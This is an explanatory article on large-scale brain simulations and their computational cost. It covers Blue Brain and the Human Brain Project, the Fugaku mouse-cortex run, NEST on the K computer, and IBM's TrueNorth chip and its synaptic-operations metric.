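|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Reduced neuron | 9 | 40,000 | 18 million | 360 |
| Detailed neuron | 300 | 40,000 | 600 million | 12,000 |
| Very detailed neuron | 700 | 40,000 | 1.4 billion | 28,000 |

By this count, simulating a neuron in the detail Markram wanted takes roughly ten thousand times as much arithmetic as simulating a point neuron. The running time should grow by less, because processors in large point-neuron simulations spend much of their time waiting for synapse data from memory, and that wait does not grow with the number of compartments.

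Even so, detailed models can be very slow. The motor cortex model has only 10,073 neurons, yet simulating one second took about two hours, 7,200 times slower than real time. The researchers used a 64-node machine with a peak of 5.16 PFlop/s, though a single run may have used only part of it. Their study took more than 100,000 simulations. The square-millimetre model has about ten times as many neurons but treats each as a point, and it has run 20 times faster than real time.

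### Blue Brain by its own standard

Markram's group published its first large reconstruction, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), six years after the letter. It covers 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The group sorted the roughly 31,000 neurons in this volume into 55 types by shape and layer, or 207 types when it also considered electrical behaviour. IBM's larger cat-scale network had about 50,000 times as many neurons.

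Nobody had a wiring diagram of this tissue, so the group inferred one. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, a later study using the model, outlines the method. An algorithm found the places where the dendrites and axons of the digital neurons came close together, then selected among these possible synapses using biological limits such as the typical number of synapses in one connection. The neurons' shapes came from real cells, but the connections between them were predicted.

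A much larger model followed in January 2026, with 4.2 million neurons in eight neighbouring areas of the same cortex and 14.2 billion synapses, including those that bring in signals from the thalamus. It has about 8% as many neurons as IBM's rat-scale run of 2007, which had 55 million. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group built the model from 1,017 reconstructed cell shapes. All but 58 of these came from slices of brain tissue, which cannot capture axons reliably beyond about one millimetre. The group also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, adult animals and other parts of the cortex.

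Reimann and colleagues then compared their predicted wiring with electron microscope images of real cortex. The rules predicted the connections of one major class of inhibitory neuron well, but two other classes connected more selectively than the closeness of their branches would suggest. Seung had criticised Blue Brain for assuming that synapses form at random wherever branches touch. The newer rules are more elaborate, but the comparison confirms that proximity is not enough to predict which neurons connect.

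The group tested whether such details matter by making a second version of the wiring that includes these preferences. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) found that inhibitory neurons in the rewired model inhibited one another more strongly and needed more outside input to reach the firing rates measured in living animals. The neurons have the same shapes and channels in both versions, so a realistic neuron can still behave unrealistically if its connections are wrong.

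The model also lacks most of the brain that normally sends signals to this patch of cortex. Isbister and colleagues replaced the missing excitatory input with noise and adjusted ten parameters that set its strength and structure. They fixed the properties of individual neurons and synapses beforehand and did not change them to get the right network activity. With these settings, the model reproduced the timing of responses to simple stimuli to within milliseconds, and the group recreated five published laboratory experiments. They had used two of the five to help set up the model, so only the other three are independent tests.

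Seung had also complained that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success, and asked how anyone could know that Markram was not a scammer too. The 2026 papers answer much of his complaint for a patch of cortex, by comparing the model's activity with measurements and reporting where the two disagree. But nobody has shown that the simulated tissue does what the real tissue does for the rat. The model also takes so much computing to run that researchers sometimes simulate only part of it. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* used a portion with about 210,000 neurons.

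### The promise of a human brain in ten years

Earlier in 2009, Markram had promised in a widely viewed lecture that a computer could simulate a human brain within ten years. IEEE Spectrum quoted him as saying that Blue Brain would search the internet and try to become more real, "Like a Pinocchio". He hoped it would eventually be conscious and talk back to him. These forecasts went far beyond anything his models could do. Modha, whom Markram accused that year of misleading the public, had made no such claims about the cat-scale run.

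The forecast helped to attract funding for the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission launched in 2013 with Markram as one of its directors and a planned budget of about €1 billion. Nautilus describes the project's main approach to simulation as bottom-up, meaning that researchers would put as much detailed data as possible into a computer and see what emerged. Markram said this would allow scientists to run drug trials on a simulated brain. Critics replied that researchers would still have to choose the lowest level of detail to model, and nobody knew which level to choose.

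Grant reported in *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project* that more than 250 European researchers signed an open letter to the Commission in 2014. They demanded more transparency and threatened not to apply for funding through the project. The threat was serious because, as Frégnac and Laurent noted in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, partner projects had to raise about half of the money. The two neuroscientists asked the project to clarify its goals and reform its management, and questioned how much neuroscience remained in what had become a large computing programme.

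Frégnac took part in the opening phase of the Human Brain Project and had spent almost 15 years coordinating the biology in similar earlier European projects, he says in NeuroPSI's *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?*, a later commentary on the project's merits and limits. After a mediation committee examined the dispute, the board took over the responsibilities of Markram and the two other executive directors.

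The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without producing the simulated human brain that Markram had forecast. It had shifted much of its effort to shared databases and computing services for neuroscientists. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons as the 4.2-million-neuron model. Other groups have since run simulations approaching human size, but these rely on simplified neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Markram had ridiculed this kind of simplification.

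### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest simulation of multi-compartment neurons so far covers the whole cortex of a mouse. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and presented it in November 2025. According to the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, it has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. That is close to the number of neurons in a real mouse cortex. It works out to about 2,900 synapses per neuron, which is near the low end of estimates.

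Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. The simulation ran at most 32 times slower than real time, GeekWire (2025) reports. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, said that slowdown factors in the thousands are not uncommon for models this detailed, even much smaller ones.

The group achieved this speed by giving each processor core very little work. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run used 145,728 nodes. Fugaku has 48 cores per node, so each core simulated only one or two neurons. In IBM's cat-scale run, each processor simulated about 11,000 point neurons, but that run was much further from real time.

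Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.31 PFlop/s, less than 2% of the 442 PFlop/s that GeekWire gives for all of Fugaku. If the machine kept up that rate for the full 32 seconds, it performed about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second. That is more than 40 times the estimate above for a neuron with 300 compartments, and about 500,000 times the estimate for a point neuron. The comparison isn't exact, because the total for Fugaku includes the synapses and any other arithmetic the program performed, but it suggests that the simple count may understate how much computation the detail requires in practice.

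The neurons are less detailed than "hundreds of compartments" might suggest. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulation program's developers, identifies them as "perisomatic" models. The Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* explains that the branches of these models have the shape of a real cell's, but the voltage-dependent channels are all at the cell body, so the branches mostly pass signals along passively. Blue Brain's neurons have such channels in their dendrites too. Neulite also replaces the real axon with a short artificial one and places synapses at random positions on the target cell, according to its *Specifications and Limitations*. The same page says the program supports only a constant current as external input.

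That last restriction makes it hard to study what the simulated cortex can do, since an animal's senses do not send its cortex a constant current. The Allen Institute's film shows the simulated cortex in a resting state. The model also lacks plasticity and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Arkhipov cautioned that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate. In its announcement, the Allen Institute nevertheless called the simulation a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex", which overstates how closely it matches a real one.

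Arkhipov also thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku at this level of detail. That is about 670 times as many neurons as in the mouse cortex. If the running time grew in proportion, the simulation would run around 21,000 times slower than real time, taking about six hours for each second of activity.

### Which details matter

Tadashi Yamazaki, who helped lead the Fugaku project, told the Allen Institute that "God is in the details" and that he believed this was also true of detailed brain models. So far this is mostly a belief, and Zanichelli and colleagues, including Arkhipov, call the question of which biological details a faithful model needs "central" and "unresolved". Their candidates include specific proteins, direct electrical contacts between neurons, neuromodulators and the brain's non-neuronal cells. A model can have hundreds of compartments per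 neuron and contain none of these, so a more detailed model does not necessarily include the details that matter.

There is good reason to think branches matter. In many real neurons, channels in the dendrites can produce local spikes, so several inputs arriving together on one branch may have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered across the cell. A basic point neuron treats the two cases alike. If the cortex relies on this effect, both point neurons and detailed neurons with passive branches leave out part of the computation.

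But a model may not need to reproduce every mechanism found in a cell, because a simpler equation might have the same effect on the cell's output. Seung agreed with Markram that real neurons are complex, but wrote that there was plenty of evidence that the weighted-voting model approximates many of them well, although it fails badly for some. Point-neuron models of the whole fly brain have also reproduced some known circuit activity. The detail needed may also depend on the model's purpose. Testing a drug that blocks an ion channel requires a model that includes the channel, but predicting behaviour may not.

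To settle the matter, researchers would have to build the same circuit at different levels of detail, fit each version to the same recordings, and compare their predictions for new recordings or behaviour. This requires data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal, which few datasets include. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, collecting as much information as possible on each individual and finding out which information a model can do without. Until someone does this for a mammal, nobody can say whether simulating one mammalian neuron for a second requires tens of thousands of operations or billions.

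## The K computer run of 2013 and the cost in time and memory

The simulation that overtook IBM's cat-scale run also used point neurons. In August 2013, a Japanese and German group announced that it had simulated one second of activity in a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. The group, led by Markus Diesmann, now at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, used the K computer in Kobe, Japan, which had been the fastest in the world two years earlier. The run took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time. That figure mostly reflects how one program used one machine, though news reports soon treated it as a measure of how far computers lagged behind brains.

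### What the group ran, and why

The simulation used 82,944 processors and about one petabyte of memory, according to *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from RIKEN, the research institute that operates the machine. It ran on NEST, a free simulator that researchers use on anything from laptops to supercomputers. NEST is now so well established that a standard industry test of processors has included it since May 2026, according to EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*.

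A year after the announcement, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) described the software and reported a slightly larger run on the same processors, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. The computer took 13 minutes to build the network and 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The detailed calculations below use this larger run.

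RIKEN said the simulation was meant to test the limits of the software and of K, and was not supposed to provide new insight into the brain. Neither document presents the work as a discovery about brains. The neurons were connected at random, and each received 6,000 synapses from neurons anywhere in the network. Four-fifths of the neurons were excitatory and one-fifth inhibitory. They fired 4.4 times per second on average, which OIST, the Okinawa research institute that took part, described as similar to the level in a real brain.

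Random wiring makes a network less like a brain but makes the test harder. In a real cortex, many connections are local, so a programmer can put neighbouring neurons on the same processor to reduce communication between processors. In a random network, every neuron is equally likely to connect to every other, which Kunkel and colleagues call the worst case for both memory and communication.

The group had a scientific reason for wanting large networks. A neuron in the cortex gets only about half its inputs from nearby cells, so a model of a small patch has to replace the other half with noise or a constant. Modellers can't solve this by simulating a larger region with fewer neurons and synapses than it really has. Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) note in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* that such reductions soon distort how the activity of pairs of neurons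 is coordinated.

### One percent of a brain

RIKEN said in its press release that the simulated network represents 1% of the brain's network, and Diesmann reasoned from this figure that a future exascale computer could simulate the whole brain. The percentage depends on the denominator used.

| Compared with | Share covered by the 2013 network |
|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons, whole brain | 2% |
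| 16 billion neurons, cortex | 11% |
| 10^15 synapses | 1% |
| 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses | 3–6% |
| 10^14 synapses | 10% |

Only the count of 10^15 synapses gives 1%. OIST's account suggests a total at least that high, since OIST describes the brain as having "hundreds of billions" of neurons with about ten thousand synapses each. That is more neurons than any recent count supports. With the better-supported synapse estimates in the fourth row, the group could have claimed a percentage several times higher.

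Its members have also used other figures. Jordan and colleagues describe networks of this size as up to 10% of the human cortex, which they take to have 10^14 synapses. In *Ready for Exascale*, a JARA press release about the same 2018 paper, Diesmann says the software can simulate about 1% of the brain's neurons "with all their connections". The 2013 network had about 2% of the neurons, but with 6,000 synapses each. The developers consider about 10,000 typical, and their other benchmark network has 11,250 per neuron, but the lower number left room in memory for more neurons.

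### From a software test to "human brain activity"

Some early coverage reported the simulation's limits but misinterpreted its speed. Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* mentioned the random connections and the 1%, but presented the run as evidence that computers were still far from matching the brain's computational power. The Conversation's *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain* equated the network with about 1% of a brain's "raw processing power", although the 1% referred to the network's size relative to the brain.

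In January 2014, a story in the British newspaper The Telegraph brought the run back into the news. *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014), which relayed that story, called it a record simulation of the human brain. UPI (2014) began with "just one second of human brain activity" and mentioned only further down that the model covered 1% of the brain. ICT Career's *Single second brain model takes supercomputer 40 minutes* left out the percentage and wrote of activity in "the entire human brain". Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* reported the 1% figure, and its subheading said that computers would not surpass the brain any time soon.

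Leaving out the 1% makes the computer look far more capable than it was. Treating the 40 minutes as a measure of the brain's lead over the computer is a different mistake, because it assumes that any simulation of the network would need all the work the computer did in that time. Kunkel and colleagues published figures that can be used to check this assumption.

### Where the petabyte went

RIKEN emphasised in its press release that each synapse between excitatory neurons had 24 bytes of memory. Eight bytes stored the synapse's strength, and another eight stored a trace of recent spikes, which the learning rule needed. Six more stored the target neuron, the delay and the synapse type, and two were empty. These synapses made up 64% of the total. The others could not learn and took 16 bytes each.

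Yet 1.07 petabytes divided by 11.1 trillion synapses is about 96 bytes per synapse. Kunkel and colleagues give the size of each kind of record, so one can estimate what used the rest of the memory.

| Contents of memory | Size | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.1 kilobytes each | 2 TB |
| Synapses | 16 or 24 bytes each | 235 TB |
| Containers for the synapses | 24 bytes per synapse | 265 TB |
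| Lookup tables | a third of a byte per neuron, in every thread | 405 TB |
| Program and message buffers | up to 600 megabytes per processor | 50 TB |

The total, about 960 terabytes, is 10% below the measured figure, and the developers say their memory model underestimates memory use. The synapses themselves account for less than a quarter of the memory in use, and neurons for almost none.

The containers and lookup tables were so large because the network was spread over so many processors. Each of K's processors has eight cores and ran one thread per core, which makes 663,552 threads in total. A neuron with 6,000 targets has no targets on more than 99% of these threads, and almost never has two on the same thread. Normally a container holds many synapses from one sender and its overhead hardly matters, but here nearly every synapse needed its own container. Every thread also kept a table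 of all 1.86 billion neurons in the network, to look up which of them had a target on that thread.

An earlier version of NEST used much more memory, 184 bytes for a lone synapse and its container. It stored the delay in eight bytes, enough for a delay of 58 million years. The new version uses three bytes, enough for almost half an hour. Changes like this let the same 196,608 threads hold 510 million neurons instead of 100 million. They also made networks of the same size run faster, probably because smaller records make better use of the processor's cache, its small store of fast memory.

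IBM's cat-scale program had used only 16 bytes per synapse in total. Kunkel and colleagues attribute this to the modular wiring of IBM's network, which allowed a more compact format, whereas NEST had to accommodate any wiring. Memory per synapse therefore also depends on how regular the connections are and how far the program exploits that regularity.

### Why one second took 40 minutes

The amount of arithmetic does not account for the run time. Updating a neuron takes about 10 floating-point operations, and the program updated each one 10,000 times per simulated second, which makes roughly 1.9 × 10^14 operations for 1.86 billion neurons. K's peak speed is about 11 PFlop/s, at which it would have finished them in less than 20 milliseconds. The network also made about 5 × 10^13 spike deliveries. Allowing a generous 100 operations for each, to cover the learning rule, adds less than half a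 second. At peak speed, K could therefore have done the network's arithmetic in real time.

What took so long was getting the spikes to their targets, which the program did in three stages:

1. After every 1.5 milliseconds of biological time, each processor sent a list of its neurons' latest spikes to all the others.
2. Each thread went through the combined list and looked up every spike in its table, to see whether the sender had a target there.
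3. If there was a target, the thread delivered the spike and, if the synapse could learn, updated its strength.

The network produced about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second, and every thread had to check all of them, though only about one in 110 had a target on that thread. Dividing 2,482 seconds by the number of spikes gives 0.3 microseconds per spike, or 600 clock cycles, which is roughly the time needed for a few reads from main memory. Each thread's lookup table took up about 600 megabytes, far too much for the cache, so a lookup usually had to wait for main memory. The checking alone could therefore explain most of the 40 minutes.

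The lists were small. The largest that Kunkel and colleagues measured on K had 568 four-byte entries, or just over two kilobytes. But each processor received a list from every other processor 667 times per simulated second. Even if every list had been that large, receiving them all at the rated speed of a single network link would have taken about 25 seconds, or about 1% of the running time.

Developers of NEST have given different accounts of the main bottleneck. Pronold and colleagues identified the delivery of spikes within each processor. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, including longtime NEST developers Diesmann and Johanna Senk, name the communication of spikes between machines. On K the two were closely linked, because sending every spike to every processor was simple but left each thread with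 billions of spikes it didn't need.

### The same networks, faster

A much smaller test by Kunkel and colleagues shows how much of the delay came from splitting the network across cores. They simulated 11,250 neurons of the same kind, with 67.5 million synapses, on a single core. One simulated second took 35.5 seconds. Each core of the K computer had only a quarter as many synapses but took 70 times as long, so the single core was about 280 times faster per synapse. It may have been a better core than K's, but a difference in hardware is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

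Adding processors could slow the program down. Jordan and colleagues tested a network of 1.15 million neurons on JUQUEEN, a supercomputer in Jülich. The 2014 version of NEST ran faster as they added processors, up to about 2,048. Beyond that it slowed down, because each extra processor added another list for all the others to read.

The new version stores the location of a neuron's targets alongside the neuron. When the neuron fires, the program sends the spike only to the processors that hold those targets, along with the exact position of the synapse in their memory. The threads no longer keep a table of the whole network or search through irrelevant spikes. Setting up the addresses takes time before the simulation starts, and each address takes up eight bytes of memory. But the simulation of the small network kept getting faster up to 8,192 processors, where one simulated second took 16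 seconds to run.

The group also ran half a billion neurons on the whole of JUQUEEN. One simulated second took about 30 minutes with the 2014 program and about 5 with the new one, so the slowdown factor fell from 1,800 to 300. The new communication scheme cut the time by about 55%, and running 64 threads per processor instead of 8 cut the remainder by 60%. The older program could not run 64 threads because it ran out of memory. The computer and the network were the same in both cases, so an estimate of how far JUQUEEN lagged behind a brain, if based on the slowdown, would have changed sixfold because of software alone.

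The new program also simulated 1.51 billion neurons with 16.8 trillion synapses on K, about 50% more synapses than the 2014 record, and still left some memory free.

### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

In 2021, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny took a different approach with GeNN, a simulator for graphics processors (GPUs), which can do a lot of arithmetic but have relatively little memory. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* describes their method. When a neuron fires, the program uses a rule to generate its targets and the strengths of its connections to them, delivers the spike, and then discards this connection data. A neuron gets the same targets each time as long as the random-number generator starts from the same value.

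Knight and Nowotny tested this on a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with one square millimetre of tissue for each. Golosio and colleagues give its size as 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At 24 bytes per synapse, the connections would take up 580 gigabytes, far more than any single GPU could hold. Golosio and colleagues, who stored the synapses, needed at least eight GPUs with 64 gigabytes each. Knight and Nowotny ran the model on one high-end GPU, and it ran faster than an earlier simulation on a cluster of ordinary processors.

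The method works well because it uses plentiful computation in place of scarce memory. A processor that would otherwise wait for memory can calculate a synapse in little extra time. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, also generated connections this way, on an experimental IBM machine built from reprogrammable chips.

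But a rule is enough only when synapse strengths are fixed, so the method could not have handled the 64% of synapses in the K run that could change. It also could not reproduce wiring copied from an actual brain unless someone found a compact rule for that wiring. For a random network with fixed strengths, though, the programmer can choose to do without almost all the memory that synapses take up.

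### A human-size count on 27 processors

Eugene Izhikevich's human-size simulation, with 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, was an even more extreme case. It took 50 days to simulate one second on 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz. He finished it on 27 October 2005, almost eight years before the K run and more than a year before IBM's first mouse-scale simulation. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces the description from his website. The network had at least as many neurons and synapses as any count of the human brain in use today. Izhikevich reported that it produced some of the rhythms seen in real brains.

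The figures are worth checking because Izhikevich seems to have presented the work only in a conference abstract. He wrote that the model covered 300 by 300 millimetres of cortex and the connected parts of the thalamus. That is more than a million neurons per square millimetre, about ten times as many as in the standard square-millimetre model. Either he packed the neurons far too densely or one of the numbers is wrong. The running time is believable, because in 50 days the processors ran about 350 clock cycles per synapse, enough to deliver a spike through each synapse if the neurons fired about once per second.

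Neither his description nor the one on acamedia.info explains how the program handled 10^15 synapses. It can't have stored them, because at one byte each they would have filled a petabyte, about as much memory as the K run used and far more than 27 processors had in 2005. He almost certainly regenerated them, which was possible because the model had no plasticity.

The table compares the processor time that different runs needed for each million synapses and each second of biological time.

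| Run | Processor cores | Synapses | Time for one simulated second | Core time per million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 27 | almost 10^15 | 50 days | 0.1 seconds |
| IBM's cat cortex, 2009 | 147,456 | 8.87 × 10^12 | 83 seconds, at one spike per neuron | 1.4 seconds |
| NEST on K, 2014 paper | 663,552 | 1.11 × 10^13 | 41 minutes | 150 seconds |
| NEST on a single core | 1 | 6.75 × 10^7 | 35.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

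The comparison is rough because the neurons in the K run fired 4.5 times per second and many of its synapses were learning, while Izhikevich's were fixed. But these differences are small compared with the more than thousandfold gap between the first and third rows. IBM's program also used far less processor time than NEST did on K. Kunkel and colleagues point out that IBM's program already sent spikes only where they were needed.

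Izhikevich's run has by far the largest slowdown factor in the table, at more than four million, but it used the least processor time per synapse. It was slow because he had very few processors.

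## TrueNorth and the measure of synaptic operations per second

The DARPA programme behind IBM's cat-scale simulation began in November 2008 and was called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). In August 2014, Modha's group presented the result, a chip called TrueNorth with a million model neurons. IBM rated it in synaptic operations per second (SOPS). An Australian university later used the same unit to claim that a machine rivalled the human brain.

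### Memory beside the processor

Neuromorphic chips divide the hardware into many small cores, each with its own neurons and the memory for their synapses, to reduce the memory delays that slowed the K computer. Only spikes travel between cores, and a core does little work when no spikes arrive. Some designs use analog circuits, in which a voltage represents the membrane potential, but IBM chose digital circuits for TrueNorth. IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM Got Brainlike Efficiency From the TrueNorth Chip* explains that digital circuits avoided errors from temperature changes and small manufacturing differences, and let IBM use a more modern production process with smaller parts.

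SyNAPSE's ultimate target was a system with 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. The target for a single chip was a million neurons. Markoff (2014) reports in *IBM Develops a New Chip That Functions Like a Brain* that Gill Pratt, who managed the programme, gave two reasons for wanting such hardware: the military needed help watching the video from its drones, and neuroscientists needed a quick way to test theories.

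*A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (Merolla, Arthur and colleagues, 2014) describes a chip with 5.4 billion transistors and 4,096 cores. Each core has 256 neurons and 256 × 256 synapses, for totals of 1,048,576 neurons and 268,435,456 synapses. IBM calls these "1 million" and "256 million" because it counts 1,024 × 1,024 as a million, as is common in computing. The chip drew 63 milliwatts while processing video, and IBM's press release (2014) gave a similar figure of 70 milliwatts for real-time operation.

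### One core, one tick

A TrueNorth core is a grid of 256 input lines running across and 256 lines running down, one for each neuron. Every crossing is a synapse, which is a single bit, either on or off. As Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016) explain in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, the strength of a synapse comes from a table stored by its neuron. The table holds four whole numbers between −255 and 255, one for each of the four types of input line. When a type 2 line carries a spike, the potential of each neuron connected to it changes by the second number in that neuron's table.

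In each time step, or tick, a neuron's potential V changes according to

V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ x_i(t) · w_i + L

where x_i is 1 if a spike has arrived on line i and 0 if not, w_i is the strength of the synapse (0 if it is off), and L is the leak. The leak is a fixed amount per tick, whereas the leaky neuron in the textbooks loses a fixed proportion of its voltage.

At each tick, 1,000 times per second, the core goes through its input lines and sends any spike that is due on a line along that line's row of synapses. Every neuron then applies its leak and compares its potential with its threshold. If the potential has reached the threshold, the neuron fires, resets and sends a message to one input line, on its own core or another, where the spike waits in a buffer until it is due.

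The table shows part of an invented core with two neurons. For each spike on a type 1 line, neuron A adds 6 and neuron B adds 3. Both subtract 4 for each spike on a type 2 line. Both start at zero, with a threshold of 10 and a leak of −1.

| Input line | Type | Spike due? | Synapse on A | Synapse on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | on | on |
| 2 | 1 | yes | on | off |
| 3 | 2 | yes | off | on |
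| 4 | 1 | no | on | on |

Neuron A reaches 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 and fires. Neuron B reaches 3 − 4 − 1 = −2 and does not fire. The core has performed four synaptic operations, one for each time a spike arrived at a synapse that is switched on. Line 4 has two synapses switched on but adds nothing to the count, because no spike arrived there.

### What the chip gave up

A neuron on TrueNorth can receive at most 256 inputs, while a cortical neuron may receive ten thousand. It can send spikes to only one input line, so all its targets are on one core. A programmer who wants a neuron to reach several cores has to make copies of it, and each copy uses one of the chip's million neurons. The design makes it impossible to meet SyNAPSE's two final targets together. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 373,000 chips, which would have 390 billion neurons, 39 times the target of 10 billion.

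The weights are also coarse. All working synapses from lines of the same type have the same effect on a given neuron, so a neuron's 256 inputs share only four strengths. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), a review of such hardware, each synapse's effect is an instantaneous pulse, and the synapses have no plasticity, so the chip cannot learn or form memories while it runs.

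In these respects TrueNorth was less like a brain than the cat-scale simulation of 2009, whose synapses could learn and imitated four types of channel. The programme's name included the words "adaptive" and "plastic", but the chip's synapses couldn't learn. In his announcement, *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), Modha wrote of adding plasticity in a later generation.

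IBM accepted these limits to save space and power. The bits for a core's 65,536 synapses take up only 8 kilobytes. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports that each core has 12.75 kilobytes of memory in total, or about 51 megabytes for the whole chip. The chip's synapses alone would have needed more than 4 gigabytes at the 16 bytes per synapse used in the cat-scale run.

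### Counting synaptic operations

A synaptic operation is the handling of one spike at one synapse. The number per second is therefore

SOPS = neurons × working synapses per neuron × spikes per neuron per second

The number of synaptic operations per second (SOPS) depends on which network the chip is running and how active that network is. IBM gave TrueNorth's efficiency as 46 billion SOPS per watt, which at 70 milliwatts comes to 3.2 billion SOPS for the chip. If half of its synapses are switched on, its neurons must fire about 24 times per second on average to reach that total, more than five times the rate in the K computer's network.

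Other figures for the chip are hard to reconcile with this one. The 2019 survey of low-power hardware repeats the 46 billion but also gives 26 picojoules per operation, or 38 billion operations per second per watt. A community website's page on the chip, *TrueNorth*, gives 58 billion SOPS and 400 billion per watt. If those two figures belong together, the chip performs 18 times as many operations as it did in the 46 billion measurement, for about twice the power. That is plausible, because part of a chip's power keeps it running regardless of the number of spikes. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) therefore lists two energy figures for each chip it compares. The global figure is the total power divided by the number of operations per second, and the incremental figure is the energy for one more operation.

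A busy network makes the chip look more efficient by the global measure. To reach 58 billion SOPS, every synapse on TrueNorth would have to be on and handle 216 spikes per second, far more than is typical in the cortex.

### Why SOPS cannot be converted into FLOP/s

In an article on the Science paper, Portside suggested that people might one day talk of SOPS instead of FLOPS. SOPS counts synaptic operations per second, while FLOPS counts floating-point operations per second, and there is no fixed conversion between them.

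If spikes arrive on 5 of a core's 256 input lines in one tick, and half of the synapses are on, the core performs 5 × 128 = 640 synaptic operations. Each operation adds small whole numbers. Spiking hardware needs no multiplication, according to lecture notes from the University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture*.

A graphics processor could do the same job by treating the core as a table of 65,536 weights. It would multiply each weight by its input, including the 251 inputs that are zero, and add up the results. That takes about 131,000 floating-point operations, or 205 per synaptic operation. A program that skips the zero inputs would need only 640 additions, or one per synaptic operation. A learning rule would require more operations per synaptic operation.

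TrueNorth's SOPS can't be converted to FLOP/s either. The chip can't multiply two arbitrary numbers with decimals, so it has no FLOP/s rating, and its billions of SOPS would be useless for forecasting the weather. SOPS also doesn't count neuron updates. TrueNorth's million neurons need a billion of these updates every second, even if none of the neurons fires.

### Compass and the 10^14-synapse run

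IBM began simulating TrueNorth years before it had a working chip. The simulator, called Compass, reproduces the hardware's behaviour spike for spike, so engineers could check the design and write applications in advance. In *Compass*, Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) report a first large run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, which ran 388 times slower than real time. By their comparison, the simulation had three times as many neurons as a human cortex but 8% of the synapses.

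The group then moved to Sequoia, a much larger supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, where the program could use 1.57 million processor cores. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) report in *10^14* that they simulated 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10^14 synapses, running 1,542 times slower than real time. The run covered 500 ticks, or half a second of simulated time, and took about 13 minutes.

The network had over six times as many neurons as a human brain because it had one neuron for every 256 synapses. The synapse total also overstates the network's size relative to a brain, because it includes all 65,536 crossings in each of the 2.084 billion simulated cores, whether the synapse there was on or off, while the count for a real brain includes only connections that exist.

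The long-range wiring came from a database of connections between regions of the macaque brain, reduced to 77 regions. Within that layout, the IBM group spread the connections as widely as possible to put the greatest strain on the computer's communication network. This tested the simulator on a network with a macaque's regional map and a synapse count in the human range.

Wong and colleagues wrote that "we have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain", and that they had simulated a computer architecture at SyNAPSE's target of 10^14 synapses. They had removed biological detail to make the hardware useful and cheap. Their disclaimer is in the second paragraph of a two-page report, which makes it far more prominent than Modha's disclaimers about the cat simulation.

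A smaller experiment from 2012 better shows what the chip achieved, because four racks of an older IBM supercomputer, with 16,384 processors, could run 81,000 simulated cores in real time. Twenty TrueNorth chips have that many cores and would draw about 1.4 watts, not counting the boards and the links between chips. Purpose-built hardware is much better than a general-purpose machine at running TrueNorth's networks, though this comparison doesn't show how well those networks imitate a brain.

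### The bee and the rodent

Markoff described TrueNorth's million neurons as "about as complex as the brain of a bee". A honeybee has about a million neurons. The limit of 256 inputs is also less of a problem for an insect than for a mammal, since neurons in the fruit fly's wiring map average only about 360 connections. But nobody had loaded a bee's wiring onto the chip, and it did not reproduce behaviors such as flying, navigating or finding flowers. It also could not learn, as bees do.

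In 2015 the comparison moved up to rodents. TechRadar's *IBM harnesses the power of the rodent for its latest AI chip* reports that IBM's system had 48 million neurons, about as many as a rodent's brain, and quotes a description of it as "the computational equivalent of a mouse's brain". Quartz likewise wrote that IBM had raised its brain chip's power to that of a rodent's brain.

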